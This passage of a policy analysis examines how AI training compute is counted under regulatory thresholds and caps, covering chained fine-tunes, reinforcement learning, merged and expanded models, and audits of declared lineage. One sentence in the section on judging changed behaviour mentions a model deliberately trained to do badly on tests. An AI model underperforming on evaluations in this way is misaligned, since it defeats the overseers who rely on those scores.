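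The table below applies each rule to the same case. Training the original model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 29% of the original amount, at a cost of about $25 million. For the export rule, the original model is closed-weight and the company is a validated end user training outside the favoured countries.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| EU one-third test | The company does not become a provider, because 29% is below a third |
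| SB 53 | The modified model's total is 1.55 × 10^26, above the limit |
| SB 1047 | The company becomes a developer, because it used more than 3 × 10^25 |
| Export rule | The company may not do the training without permission, because 29% exceeds 25% |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | The further training counts towards the total, because 29% exceeds 15% |

### A chain of three modifiers

A test applied to each modification separately can miss a large change made in several steps. Suppose training the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and three unrelated companies, A, B and C, each in turn train the latest version with another 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold is a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so none of them crosses it.

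| Version | Total (FLOP) | Latest addition as a share of the version it started from | All additions as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 × 10^25 | | |
| After A | 1.59 × 10^25 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| After B | 1.98 × 10^25 | 24.5% | 65% |
| After C | 2.37 × 10^25 | 19.7% | 97.5% |

The final model has used nearly twice as much training compute as the original, yet no one has become a new provider under the one-third test. If one company had done all the additional training in a single run, it would have become a provider well before it was halfway through.

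Two features of the test allow this: it measures each company's addition separately, and its denominator can grow. The phrase "original model" might mean the model at the start of the chain or the version that the modifier received. Under the second reading, the threshold rises with every step, so someone who adds 33% each time can multiply the total almost tenfold in eight rounds without crossing it. Fixing the denominator at 1.2 × 10^25 stops the threshold from rising, but A, B and C would each still be at 32.5%, so a regulator also has to add their additions together.

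With both corrections, B crosses the line, because the additions by then amount to 65% of the original. The denominator can't stay fixed forever, though. Once the additions have passed a third, every later modifier would become a provider, including a student who teaches the model Welsh. The rule needs to restart whenever somebody becomes responsible:

additions since the last version with a provider ÷ that version's total > 1/3

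B becomes the provider of a model with 1.98 × 10^25 FLOP, and the count for the next company, C, starts from that figure. C adds only 19.7%, so it does not become a provider.

This is somewhat hard on B, which did no more training than A and becomes responsible only because it came later. B also has to know what A did. It would have to document both companies' training, because nobody would document A's if B's duties covered only its own modification, as they would under the EU's rules. A legislator could spare B by adding up only the training done by one company and its affiliates. That would catch a developer that deliberately splits a run, which seems to be the aim of Pistillo and Villalobos's aggregate wording, but it would miss the chain of independent companies.

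The total is much simpler to determine. It includes all the compute used so far to train a version's weights, no matter who used it. Under a cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, A's and B's versions are legal and C's is not, even though C added no more compute than they did. C can avoid breaking the law only if it learns the running total before it starts training.

### Reinforcement learning and the size of post-training

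These thresholds were set when training after pre-training used little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so thresholds of 15% or a third left a wide margin. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B fits that pattern, at about 1%. By early 2025, post-training for reasoning models had used up much of that margin. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training made up about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, and the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

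R1-Zero's training used a fifth as much compute as its base model's training, which is above Pistillo and Villalobos's threshold and below the EU's. If an outside company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, raising its AIME score to 71%, the company would not have counted as a provider under the EU's one-third test. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, o1 would probably have fallen below both thresholds, since its extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

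The 15% derivation can't account for such gains because it relies on the Chinchilla law, which predicts how well a model guesses the next token of ordinary text after pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at mathematics without improving its predictions of web text, and may even make them slightly worse. A minimum detectable fall in loss is therefore a poor test of whether such a model has gained an ability. To set a comparable threshold for reinforcement learning, researchers would have to measure how test scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute. That relationship probably depends on the base model, the tasks and the quality of the scoring, so one percentage may not fit every case.

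The compute is also harder to count, because the total depends on whether the modifier includes the compute used to generate and score practice answers. For example, an outside company might train DeepSeek's V3-Base on 4 trillion tokens of practice answers. V3-Base has 37 billion active parameters, and its pre-training used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the company counts | Calculation | FLOP | Share of the original |
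|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights only | 6 × 37 billion × 4 trillion | 8.9 × 10^23 | 27% |
| Updates, generation and reference scoring | 10 × 37 billion × 4 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 45% |

Whether the company is a provider depends on which counting method is used. If practice answers count, as they probably do under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier reaches a third of the original's compute once the practice answers contain a fifth as many tokens as the original pre-training text. For V3-Base, that is about 3 trillion tokens, which is very large for an independent company but plausible for a well-funded laboratory that starts from open weights.

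SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". A developer could have argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, uses no additional data. The argument is weak, since the tasks and scores are new information, but a statute can avoid it by naming reinforcement learning in its definition.

### Small fine-tunes with large effects

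At the other extreme, some fine-tunes use very little compute and still change a model a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one exception to their reasoning, UL2R, a method that continues training a language model with a different mixture of objectives. They quote a report that it can drastically improve performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. They also plot test scores for the model families Bloomz and Flan, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute in all three, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that it can have a significant effect on capabilities, particularly in narrow tasks.

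In the s1 experiment, fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's AIME score but used less than 1/100,000 of the compute needed to reach the EU's one-third threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos answer that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities. They cite studies of models' internal workings which found that it mostly enhances mechanisms the model already had or adds a thin layer on top of them. This fits the evidence from s1 and supports leaving a small fine-tune's own FLOP out of the total, where they would make no visible difference anyway. The finding is less helpful for deciding who should be responsible. If a fine-tuned model can reliably use a dangerous ability that its base model couldn't, the company that fine-tuned it has changed the risk, even if the ability already existed in some form.

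No threshold based on share of compute can separate these cases from harmless ones. A threshold of a third, or even 15%, would leave out s1 and probably o1, while one low enough to include s1 would also include nearly every hobbyist project in a public repository.

### Judging a modification by changed behaviour

An alternative to counting compute is to test how the model changed. The EU's underlying standard already depends on whether there was a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third share of compute is only a convenient sign of such a change. To apply the standard directly, a modifier or regulator would run the original and modified versions on the same tests, under the same conditions, and compare the results. Tests of general ability would show whether the model had become more capable, tests across a wide range of subjects would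 show whether it had become more general, and specialised tests would check for dangerous skills or weaker refusals.

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, took a related approach to the main limit. It would have covered models with "similar or greater performance" to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. A small model that performed well enough would have been covered however it was trained, so developers could not have avoided coverage by splitting their training or moving it into fine-tuning. The legislature replaced this wording with the compute and cost figures.

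Testing takes more resources than adding up FLOP, and the burden is greatest for small modifications. Suppose a regulator requires 10,000 questions and each answer takes 5,000 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model like s1, testing the model before and after fine-tuning takes about 2 × 2 × 32 billion × 50 million, or 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the compute used for the fine-tuning. Tests of long, independent work or of biological knowledge cost much more because they need realistic environments or expert graders. A regulator could not require all this for each of the more than 80,000 modified Llama models.

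Small changes also take many questions to detect. If two models score near 50% on separate sets of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.5 ÷ n). A difference of 2 percentage points equals two standard errors only when n reaches 5,000. With 30 questions, the number in the 2024 AIME, the difference has to be about 26 points to equal two standard errors. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, because the questions are then equally hard for both. If a modifier runs 50 different tests, a few will probably show an apparent change by chance.

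The regulator would then have to decide how much change is significant. Tülu's three-point gain from preference tuning might be a real improvement, but few people would call the result a different model. Fine-tuning a model to speak fluent Welsh might raise one score by 40 points without raising safety concerns, while a 5-point improvement in planning a cyberattack could matter much more. A single average score would hide the cyberattack gain, so the law would need separate limits for particular abilities, and officials would have to keep changing the tests as models learned to pass them.

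Scores also depend on how people run a model. Making s1 think for longer raised its AIME score without changing its weights. A modifier could hide a real gain by giving the original model generous thinking time and the modified version very little. The regulator would have to test both versions with the same tools, instructions and thinking time, and look for evidence that the developer had deliberately trained the model to do badly on the tests.

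Timing is the most awkward drawback for a prohibition. A modifier can calculate before training whether a planned run will exceed a third of the original model's compute, but can measure behaviour only after the modified version exists. Testing checkpoints during training would shorten the delay but would require repeating the tests many times.

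## Counting merged and expanded models

A fine-tuned model has one parent, so each stage of training adds to its total. A merged model has several parents, which usually descend from the same base model. A regulator that adds up the parents' totals therefore counts the base model's training more than once. In the example below, three ways of counting the same training runs give 9.5 × 10^24, 1.05 × 10^25 and 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the merged model is legal only by the first count.

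### Averages, task vectors and mixtures

The simplest merge averages the weights of k models that have the same structure:

merged weights = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) ÷ k

Here θ₁ stands for all the weights of the first model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the averaging of checkpoints from a single run to Stochastic Weight Averaging, a 2018 technique that produced models that performed better on new data. Developers call an average of separate fine-tunes of one base model a model soup. Wortsman and colleagues introduced soups in 2022, and Song and Zheng cite their work as evidence that a merged model can outperform the individual fine-tuned models.

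Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023, works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is a task vector, and the developer adds several of them to the base weights, θ₀:

merged weights = θ₀ + α₁ × (θ₁ − θ₀) + α₂ × (θ₂ − θ₀) + …

The α values set how strongly each change applies. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after training on mathematics and 0.47 after training on Welsh. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so the merged weight is 0.53 if both α values are 1. If both are ½, it is 0.515, the average of the two trained weights. Developers could now combine models that had learned different tasks into one that handled all of them.

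In the example, the two changes partly cancel out. TIES, a refinement of task arithmetic, reduces such conflicts by discarding the smallest changes and, for each weight, keeping only the remaining changes that agree with the dominant direction. DARE drops most of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. In evolutionary merging, software tries many ways of combining the models, tests the results and varies the best ones.

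A developer can also keep the specialists' weights side by side in a mixture of experts. A small network called a router decides which experts process each token:

output = g₁ × expert₁(token) + g₂ × expert₂(token) + …

Most of the g values are zero. Mistral AI's Mixtral, for example, has eight experts and uses two for each token. A developer who builds a mixture from existing models normally has to train at least the router.

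### Merging takes almost no computation

Averaging nine 72-billion-parameter models takes about nine operations per weight, or 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Training one of them on two tokens would take more compute. *MergePipe* (2026), which describes a system for large merges, treats disk access as the main bottleneck, because a merge reads and writes tens to hundreds of gigabytes but does comparatively little computation.

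Counting only the last run gives a merged model a total of practically zero. An evolutionary search for merge recipes adds little. Testing 1,000 recipes for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions each, with 500-token answers, uses about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires a report.

### Why the parents usually share a base

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces one that works far worse than either. Song and Zheng explain that a network's internal units have no fixed order. Shuffling the units in a layer and adjusting the connections to match gives a network that behaves identically. A network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L such versions, or about 1.3 × 10^13 for just two layers of ten units. Two independently trained networks will almost certainly have units in unrelated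 orders, so averaging them mixes parts that do different jobs. Software can try to match up the units first, but differences in the networks' internal signals may still spoil the merge.

Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint avoids this problem, because each unit keeps the role it acquired in pre-training. It also keeps the models close together. For two fully trained models, Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage from averaging:

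error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (S ÷ 8) × (distance between the models)²

S is an upper bound on the curvature of the error as the weights change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so the possible damage stays small.

The parent models in a successful merge normally share most of their training. The compute total therefore depends more on how a regulator counts that shared training than on anything the developer did afterwards.

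### What merging achieves

Early experiments mostly merged two or three models, each with fewer than 7 billion parameters. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested merges of up to eight experts, built on Google's PaLM-2 models with up to 64 billion parameters, and found that larger experts merged better.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, carried out a much larger test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine subjects, including algebra, physics and programming. They then evaluated 10,866 merged models, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. One formula fitted the average error for all four methods:

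average error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of experts, A sets how much adding experts can reduce the error, and b is a small correction. The floor is the error that remains however many experts the developer adds, and it falls as the base model gets larger. With nine experts, the error was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Six experts were typically enough to get 90% of the improvement from all nine. By the eighth expert, the four methods were within about 2% of each other.

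Wang and colleagues also compared merging with fine-tuning a single model on all nine subjects. Merging nearly matched the fine-tuned model's performance and used negligible chip time. That presumably counts only the merge, since someone first had to train the nine experts. Merging therefore still requires training but splits it into separate runs, which matters for any per-run cap.

Merged models can exceed their best parent in breadth. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a merged model made smaller errors across nine subjects than a single expert did on average, but the results don't show that it beat the algebra expert at algebra. Error on single subjects also fell as more experts were merged, but each curve appears to start from the average of all nine experts, most of which were trained on other subjects. Scores on practical tests improved too, though they were noisier and levelled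 off after about three experts. Song and Zheng report that merged models have topped public leaderboards, including the Open LLM Leaderboard, but those rankings average several tests, so they also favour breadth.

Companies use merging in commercial models for the same reason. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on an AI model that the Canadian company Cohere built for businesses, says merging helped it combine expert-level performance in several areas in one model. Erben and colleagues note that some developers routinely merge parallel branches of training, and cite Meta's Llama 3.

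Fine-tuning the parent models for longer can make the merged model worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image-recognition experts after 256 and 2,048 steps of fine-tuning. The longer training raised their average accuracy on their own tasks from 88.4% to 90.0%. But with three common merging methods (task arithmetic, TIES and DARE), the models merged from the 256-step experts were about 3% more accurate than those merged from the 2,048-step experts. The gap was larger for language tasks. A compute total that includes the experts' fine-tuning would therefore rank the less accurate merged models higher, although the difference would be tiny compared with the compute used to train a large base model.

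### Counting each run once

Full-lineage counting needs a procedure that includes every ancestor without counting any of them twice:

1. Give each training run an identifier, and record its FLOP and the weights it started from.
2. Begin with the merged model and list the runs that produced its parents.
3. Trace each parent's starting weights back to the run that produced them, and continue until every path ends in random weights.
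4. Delete repeated identifiers from the list and add up the FLOP of the runs that remain.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains one copy further on mathematics with 1 × 10^24 FLOP and another on programming with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing their totals to 9 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then merges the two copies by averaging their weights.

| Rule | Calculation (× 10^24) | Merged model's total (FLOP) | Under a cap of 10^25 |
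|---|---|---|---|
| Last run only | The merge itself | Practically 0 | Legal |
| Simple addition of the parents' totals | 9 + 9.5 | 1.85 × 10^25 | Illegal |
| Each run once | 8 + 1 + 1.5 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Illegal |
| Largest parent | The larger of 9 and 9.5 | 9.5 × 10^24 | Legal |

Simple addition counts 8 × 10^24 FLOP that were never performed, and the error grows with the number of parents. If a developer averages the last ten checkpoints of a run that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, simple addition gives almost 9 × 10^25, though averaging checkpoints is a routine way to finish training. The largest-parent rule undercounts. It leaves out the mathematics branch, whose results are in the merged weights, and it leaves out more when there are more branches. Four branches of 1.9 × 10^24 would each have a total of 9.9 × 10^24, and so would their merger, although the developer had used 1.56 × 10^25. Under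 this rule, a company could split one illegal run into parallel legal ones and merge the results.

The procedure works only if the register divides a run wherever another model branches off. Suppose both branches started from a checkpoint saved when the base run had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the base run then continued to 8 × 10^24. The last 2 × 10^24 contributed nothing to either branch, so the merged model's total is (6 + 1 + 1.5) × 10^24, or 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is legal. If the register had a single entry for the whole base run, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the model would be banned.

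Counting each run once gives the exact amount of compute used, but it overstates how much merging improves the model. Suppose each branch takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The merged model's total is 9.8 × 10^24 with six branches and 1.01 × 10^25 with seven. If the results of Wang and colleagues carry over, the seventh, eighth and ninth branches together bring only the last tenth of the improvement, so the seventh would make the model illegal while barely changing it.

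The European Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the weights that go into a merge, but they give no rule for parents that share a base model. Counting each training run once fits that wording best. Adding the parents' totals would count the base model's compute more than once, and counting only the largest parent would leave out compute used to train some of the combined weights. With each run counted once, the merged model in the example would cross the EU's threshold, although neither parent does.

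The result is less clear for the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The guidelines don't settle whether updates to the parent models count as updates to the merged model. If they do, a base of 8 × 10^22 FLOP with two branches of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP each gives a merged model with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold.

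### Should mixtures follow a different rule?

For merged models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting each training run once, whether the parents are checkpoints or separately trained specialists. For mixtures of experts built from existing models, they recommend counting the largest parent's compute instead of the sum. If a developer joins ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, the mixture's total is 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26.

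Erben and colleagues base this on a comparison with ensembles, in which several models stay separate and a program chooses among them or their answers. They wouldn't add the members' compute together, because an ensemble mostly makes better use of abilities its members already have. They think mixtures built from existing models are similar.

The comparison is reasonable for a mixture that only directs each question to a suitable expert, because its answer to any one question is about as good as the best expert's. Counting every expert would also produce an odd result under a cap. A company could run ten legal models behind a program that chose between them, but would break the law by storing the same weights in one file with a router.

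A lower count is much harder to defend for mixtures than for averages. Averaging ten models produces a model the size of one and loses some of what each learned, while a mixture keeps every expert's weights. If the total is meant to measure how much training survives in the final model, a mixture's total should be at least as high as an average's. Erben and colleagues also write that merging has diminishing returns, so that adding the parents' full compute overstates the merged model's ability. That would be an argument for discounting merges too.

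Erben and colleagues' advice on models that handle several kinds of input creates a further conflict. If a developer trains a text model and an image model separately and joins them before release, they add the two totals. Suppose the text model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the image model 3 × 10^24. As parts of a multimodal model, they total 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer instead describes them as two experts with a router, the total is 9 × 10^24. A cap of 10^25 would therefore prohibit the model under the first description but not the second.

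Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the largest-parent rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. If nine models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP have no common base, their training took 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the combined model would count as 9.9 × 10^24. The researchers still recommend the rule because it is practical and nobody has shown that developers exploit it, and they suggest that regulators reconsider if developers do. This is sensible for a threshold, but a cap would give developers a far stronger reason to exploit the rule.

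The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP also overstates the burden of a stricter rule, because it assumes that the ten models share no training compute. If they all branch from one base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and each branch adds 10^24 FLOP, counting each training run once gives a total of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

A better dividing line is whether the developer has combined the weights or trained the parts together. In either case, the training compute of all the ancestors should count, because averaged weights can no longer be separated and joint training changes each expert to suit the others. If a developer only adds a router and leaves the experts unchanged, a law could treat them as separate models and require each to be under the cap. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar line for separately trained networks, but the European Commission's rule on existing weights makes no exception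 for mixtures.

### Expanded models

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways to expand a trained model. A developer can derive the new parameters from the old ones, for example by copying layers, or initialise them separately. Copying takes no arithmetic. In further training, the enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size that starts from random weights.

Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then duplicates its layers, bringing it to about 60 billion parameters, and trains it on another 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Last-run counting includes only the second stage, while full-lineage counting includes both, for a total of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the AI Act to count both stages, and the Commission's guidelines later confirmed this. They found it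 unclear whether the American reporting rule then in force would also count both.

Including both stages may still understate what the model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to reach a given performance. The studies behind that range include these results:

| Method | Model trained | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| LiGO | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% |
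| LiGO | BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| Mango | BERT-Base | 39.2% |
| Mango | GPT-Base | 59.9% |
| Mango | DeiT-B, an image model | 76.4% |

To compensate, they suggest a lower threshold for expanded models. In the EU it would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 if regulators want to allow for the largest saving. The 60-billion-parameter model would fall between these two thresholds.

The evidence for either number is thin. The models in the table have at most a few hundred million parameters, and the highest saving comes from an image model. The savings are also hard to combine with full-lineage counting. If a study leaves out the compute used to train the small model, part of the saving is compute that was used earlier, and a rule that both counts the small model and lowers the threshold corrects for that compute twice. But in one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the small model took only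 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model still reached the same performance as ordinary training while using about half the compute. That saving is a real gain in efficiency, which counting earlier runs wouldn't reveal. Other improvements in training methods also save compute, though, and a law that singled out expansion would encourage developers to use one it didn't name.

### Parents from different owners

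Someone who merges other companies' models may be unable to calculate the total training compute. Suppose one company publishes the mathematics branch from the earlier example, another publishes the programming branch, and a third merges them. If the publishers disclose only their totals, 9 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the third company can't tell how much training the two branches share. A merged model's true total always lies between the largest parent's total and the sum of all the parents' totals. In this case the range is 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the cap.

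The third company needs a list of runs with identifiers that match across companies. A law could require publishers to provide one and treat parents as unrelated when they don't. The merged model would then get the higher total, which gives everyone involved a reason to disclose the shared base. (If the publishers disagree about it, a regulator has to test whether the models share an ancestor.)

Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't avoid a threshold by passing openly released checkpoints between them. Without such a partnership, their exemption for open resources applies, and the merged model's counted compute is almost zero. For example, ten laboratories could each publish a branch of the same base model, and anyone could merge the branches without counting any of the earlier training compute. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced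 and federated development, in which many participants train parts of a model, to later, more detailed standards.

The EU's one-third test for modifiers doesn't fill this gap. Merging takes almost no compute, so the third company would not become a provider. Even if the Commission counted the programming branch as part of a modification to the mathematics model, the branch would amount to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17% of that model's total. The merged model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold with no provider responsible for it.

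Under a cap that bans possession, the third company would break the law by combining two legal downloads. Merging them requires only enough storage for the files, not a cluster, so limits on chips won't prevent it. Nor can the publishers once their weights are public. If each run counts once, a base model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP allows only 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training across all the branches anyone merges. Two laboratories unaware of each other can together use that up while each stays within the law.

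## Checking a declared lineage

Two laboratories can push a merged model over a compute cap without knowing it, and a company that knows has a reason to leave a parent model out of its declaration. A regulator therefore has to check both the declared compute and the declared ancestors. An auditor would start with the developer's records, compare different estimates of the compute, and then look at how well the model performs. Testing a model's ancestry requires access to the model, and finding undeclared training requires records from cloud companies.

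### Records the auditor needs

The auditor starts with the developer's itemised account and the cluster logs behind it. To check the parameter formula, the auditor also needs token counts, the typical length of the training texts and a diagram of how data moved between models. Hardware fails about every half hour on a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes a separate log for every chip unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages instead.

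For a derived model, the records should also identify the exact checkpoint where training began and every outside model that supplied data. A product name is not enough because it can have two meanings, as "DeepSeek-V3" does. Developers should also record the order in which they trained the model on its pre-training text, because one of the ancestry tests described below depends on it.

### Comparing the estimates

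Suppose the company from the EU example declares 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and its logs show 4,000 H100 chips running for 75 days at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives 4,000 × 10^15 × 6.48 million seconds × 0.4, which is also 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor can confirm the chips and the dates from invoices or a visit, but utilisation is harder to confirm afterwards. The same chips would have done 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and about 1.6 × 10^25 at 60%, so the chips and dates alone don't establish whether the company exceeded a cap of 10^25.

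Across the 23 models, the two formulas differed by an average factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. Earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues found a maximum difference of about a factor of two. The models' developers had published the necessary figures and probably had little to hide, so the comparison shows the normal size of measurement error but not how often the check would catch a false declaration.

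Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than ten times as an example of an implausible difference. That threshold is far too loose for enforcing a cap. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could declare 2 × 10^24 from the parameter formula while its chip records showed 1.9 × 10^25, and the gap would still be under ten times. Asking for an explanation whenever the two figures differ by more than a factor of two would fit the evidence better.

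Electricity use gives a third estimate. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run in the example uses about 10 gigawatt-hours. A reading of 20 gigawatt-hours would mean the chips ran longer than the company declared or the site also did other work, such as answering customers' questions.

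These comparisons catch mistakes and careless omissions. They are much worse at detecting fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer supplies most of the figures and can make them agree. A meter reading from the electricity supplier would be more independent than the developer's energy estimate.

### Models that perform too well

Scaling laws predict a model's error from its compute, so an auditor can use them in reverse to infer compute from the error, or from test scores that track it. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be clearly below a threshold. The method requires no confidential records.

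The result is imprecise even for ordinary models, because only a small part of a model's loss depends on compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, a loss 1% lower than expected suggests about 1.7 times as much compute, and a loss 2% lower suggests about three times as much. But loss also varies by about 1% for other reasons.

Better algorithms make the inference even less reliable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model trained two years after the comparison models can look as if it used nine times as much compute as it did. The auditor therefore has to compare models of about the same age.

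Good data raises scores without further training compute, as s1's selected examples did, so it has the same effect on scores as hidden compute. Distillation has an even larger effect. An auditor who saw only the AIME score of R1's 32-billion-parameter student might suspect a large undeclared training run. A large run did take place, but it trained the teacher, and the European Commission's rules don't count its compute toward the student's total.

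An unusually high score is therefore a reason to ask where the data came from, but it does not show that the declared total is false. A developer with poor methods can use a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model, so an ordinary score does not confirm the declared total.

### Testing a fine-tuned model's weights

A fine-tuned model keeps traces of its parent that further training does not easily remove. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses one such trace, the arbitrary order of a network's internal units. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the two started from different random weights, the pairing looks like a random shuffle. With five units, a perfectly ordered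 pairing would arise by chance once in 120 tries. It is far less likely in a real model, because layers have thousands of units and the test combines the results from every layer.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a pairing at least that orderly if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that share Llama 7B's architecture. They identified all 69 related pairs, and in the examples they list, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Even if the 69 trials had been independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4%. They were not fully independent, because the same models appear in many pairs.

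The test also worked on Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. That is 37.5% of the number of tokens used to train Llama 2 itself, which exceeds the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as a new provider. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and the test did not identify them as related.

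The auditor can set the false-positive rate by choosing a cutoff for the p-value. With a cutoff of 0.01, comparing one model with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches. A cutoff of one in a hundred million would produce almost none and still detect relationships as clear as those in the experiment.

This exact test requires the weights of both models and the same architecture. A more flexible version also works across architectures and can compare individual layers. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Under the European Commission's rule on existing weights, the larger model's training compute would count towards the smaller model's total. The flexible version has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to what a true p-value would give.

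A match shows that two models share an origin, but not necessarily that one descends from the other. Tülu 405B should match Llama 3.1 405B and every other fine-tune of Llama. The test does not establish which checkpoint a developer started from or how much training followed. To estimate total compute, the auditor mainly needs to identify the base model, since its training usually makes up most of the total. The EU's one-third test depends on the amount of later training, which the auditor has to take from the developer's logs.

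### Testing a fine-tuned model through its answers

If a developer offers a model only through an API, the auditor has to work from its outputs. Similar answers alone are poor evidence of shared lineage. When Zhu and colleagues compared output probabilities, Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did from each other.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model derives from another, using the agreement between unrelated models as a baseline. The researchers send short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of control models, and record the first token of each answer. The test identifies a model as the parent only if that model's answers match the suspect's significantly more often than those of every other model in the comparison.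 The controls are essential because the most similar pair of pre-trained models in one benchmark chose the same token for 64% of the prompts.

With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With more prompts, it found more relatives but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. Naming one suspected parent in advance, as an auditor checking a declared parent can, brought the share of correct reports close to 100%. A poor choice of controls can ruin the test. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of its reports on the more varied benchmark were correct.

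These figures come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, whose developers were not trying to hide the models' origins. The share of correct reports also depends on the proportion of derived models among those tested. In the larger benchmark, 383 of 531 models were derived, so a regulator searching a population with few derivatives should expect a larger share of its accusations to be false.

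A stronger test is possible if the parent's developer cooperates. It relies on the fact that language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability the suspect model assigns to passages from the parent's training data, then check whether it is higher for passages that came later in the parent's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow the parent's order, even if both models were trained on the same texts.

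Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of the Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million. The auditor needs the parent's training data in its original order and the suspect's token probabilities, which can be estimated from repeated answers. For a closed parent, only the developer can supply the data, so a law would have to require developers to keep it.

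The same approach can work using only text the model wrote. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the auditor must repeat the last part of the parent's training several times, reshuffling the data each time. Repeating even 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training once would take about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft agreement. An inspector under that agreement would need an exemption to run the second version.

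| Test | Access needed | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | 21 models with the Llama 7B design | All 69 related pairs found |
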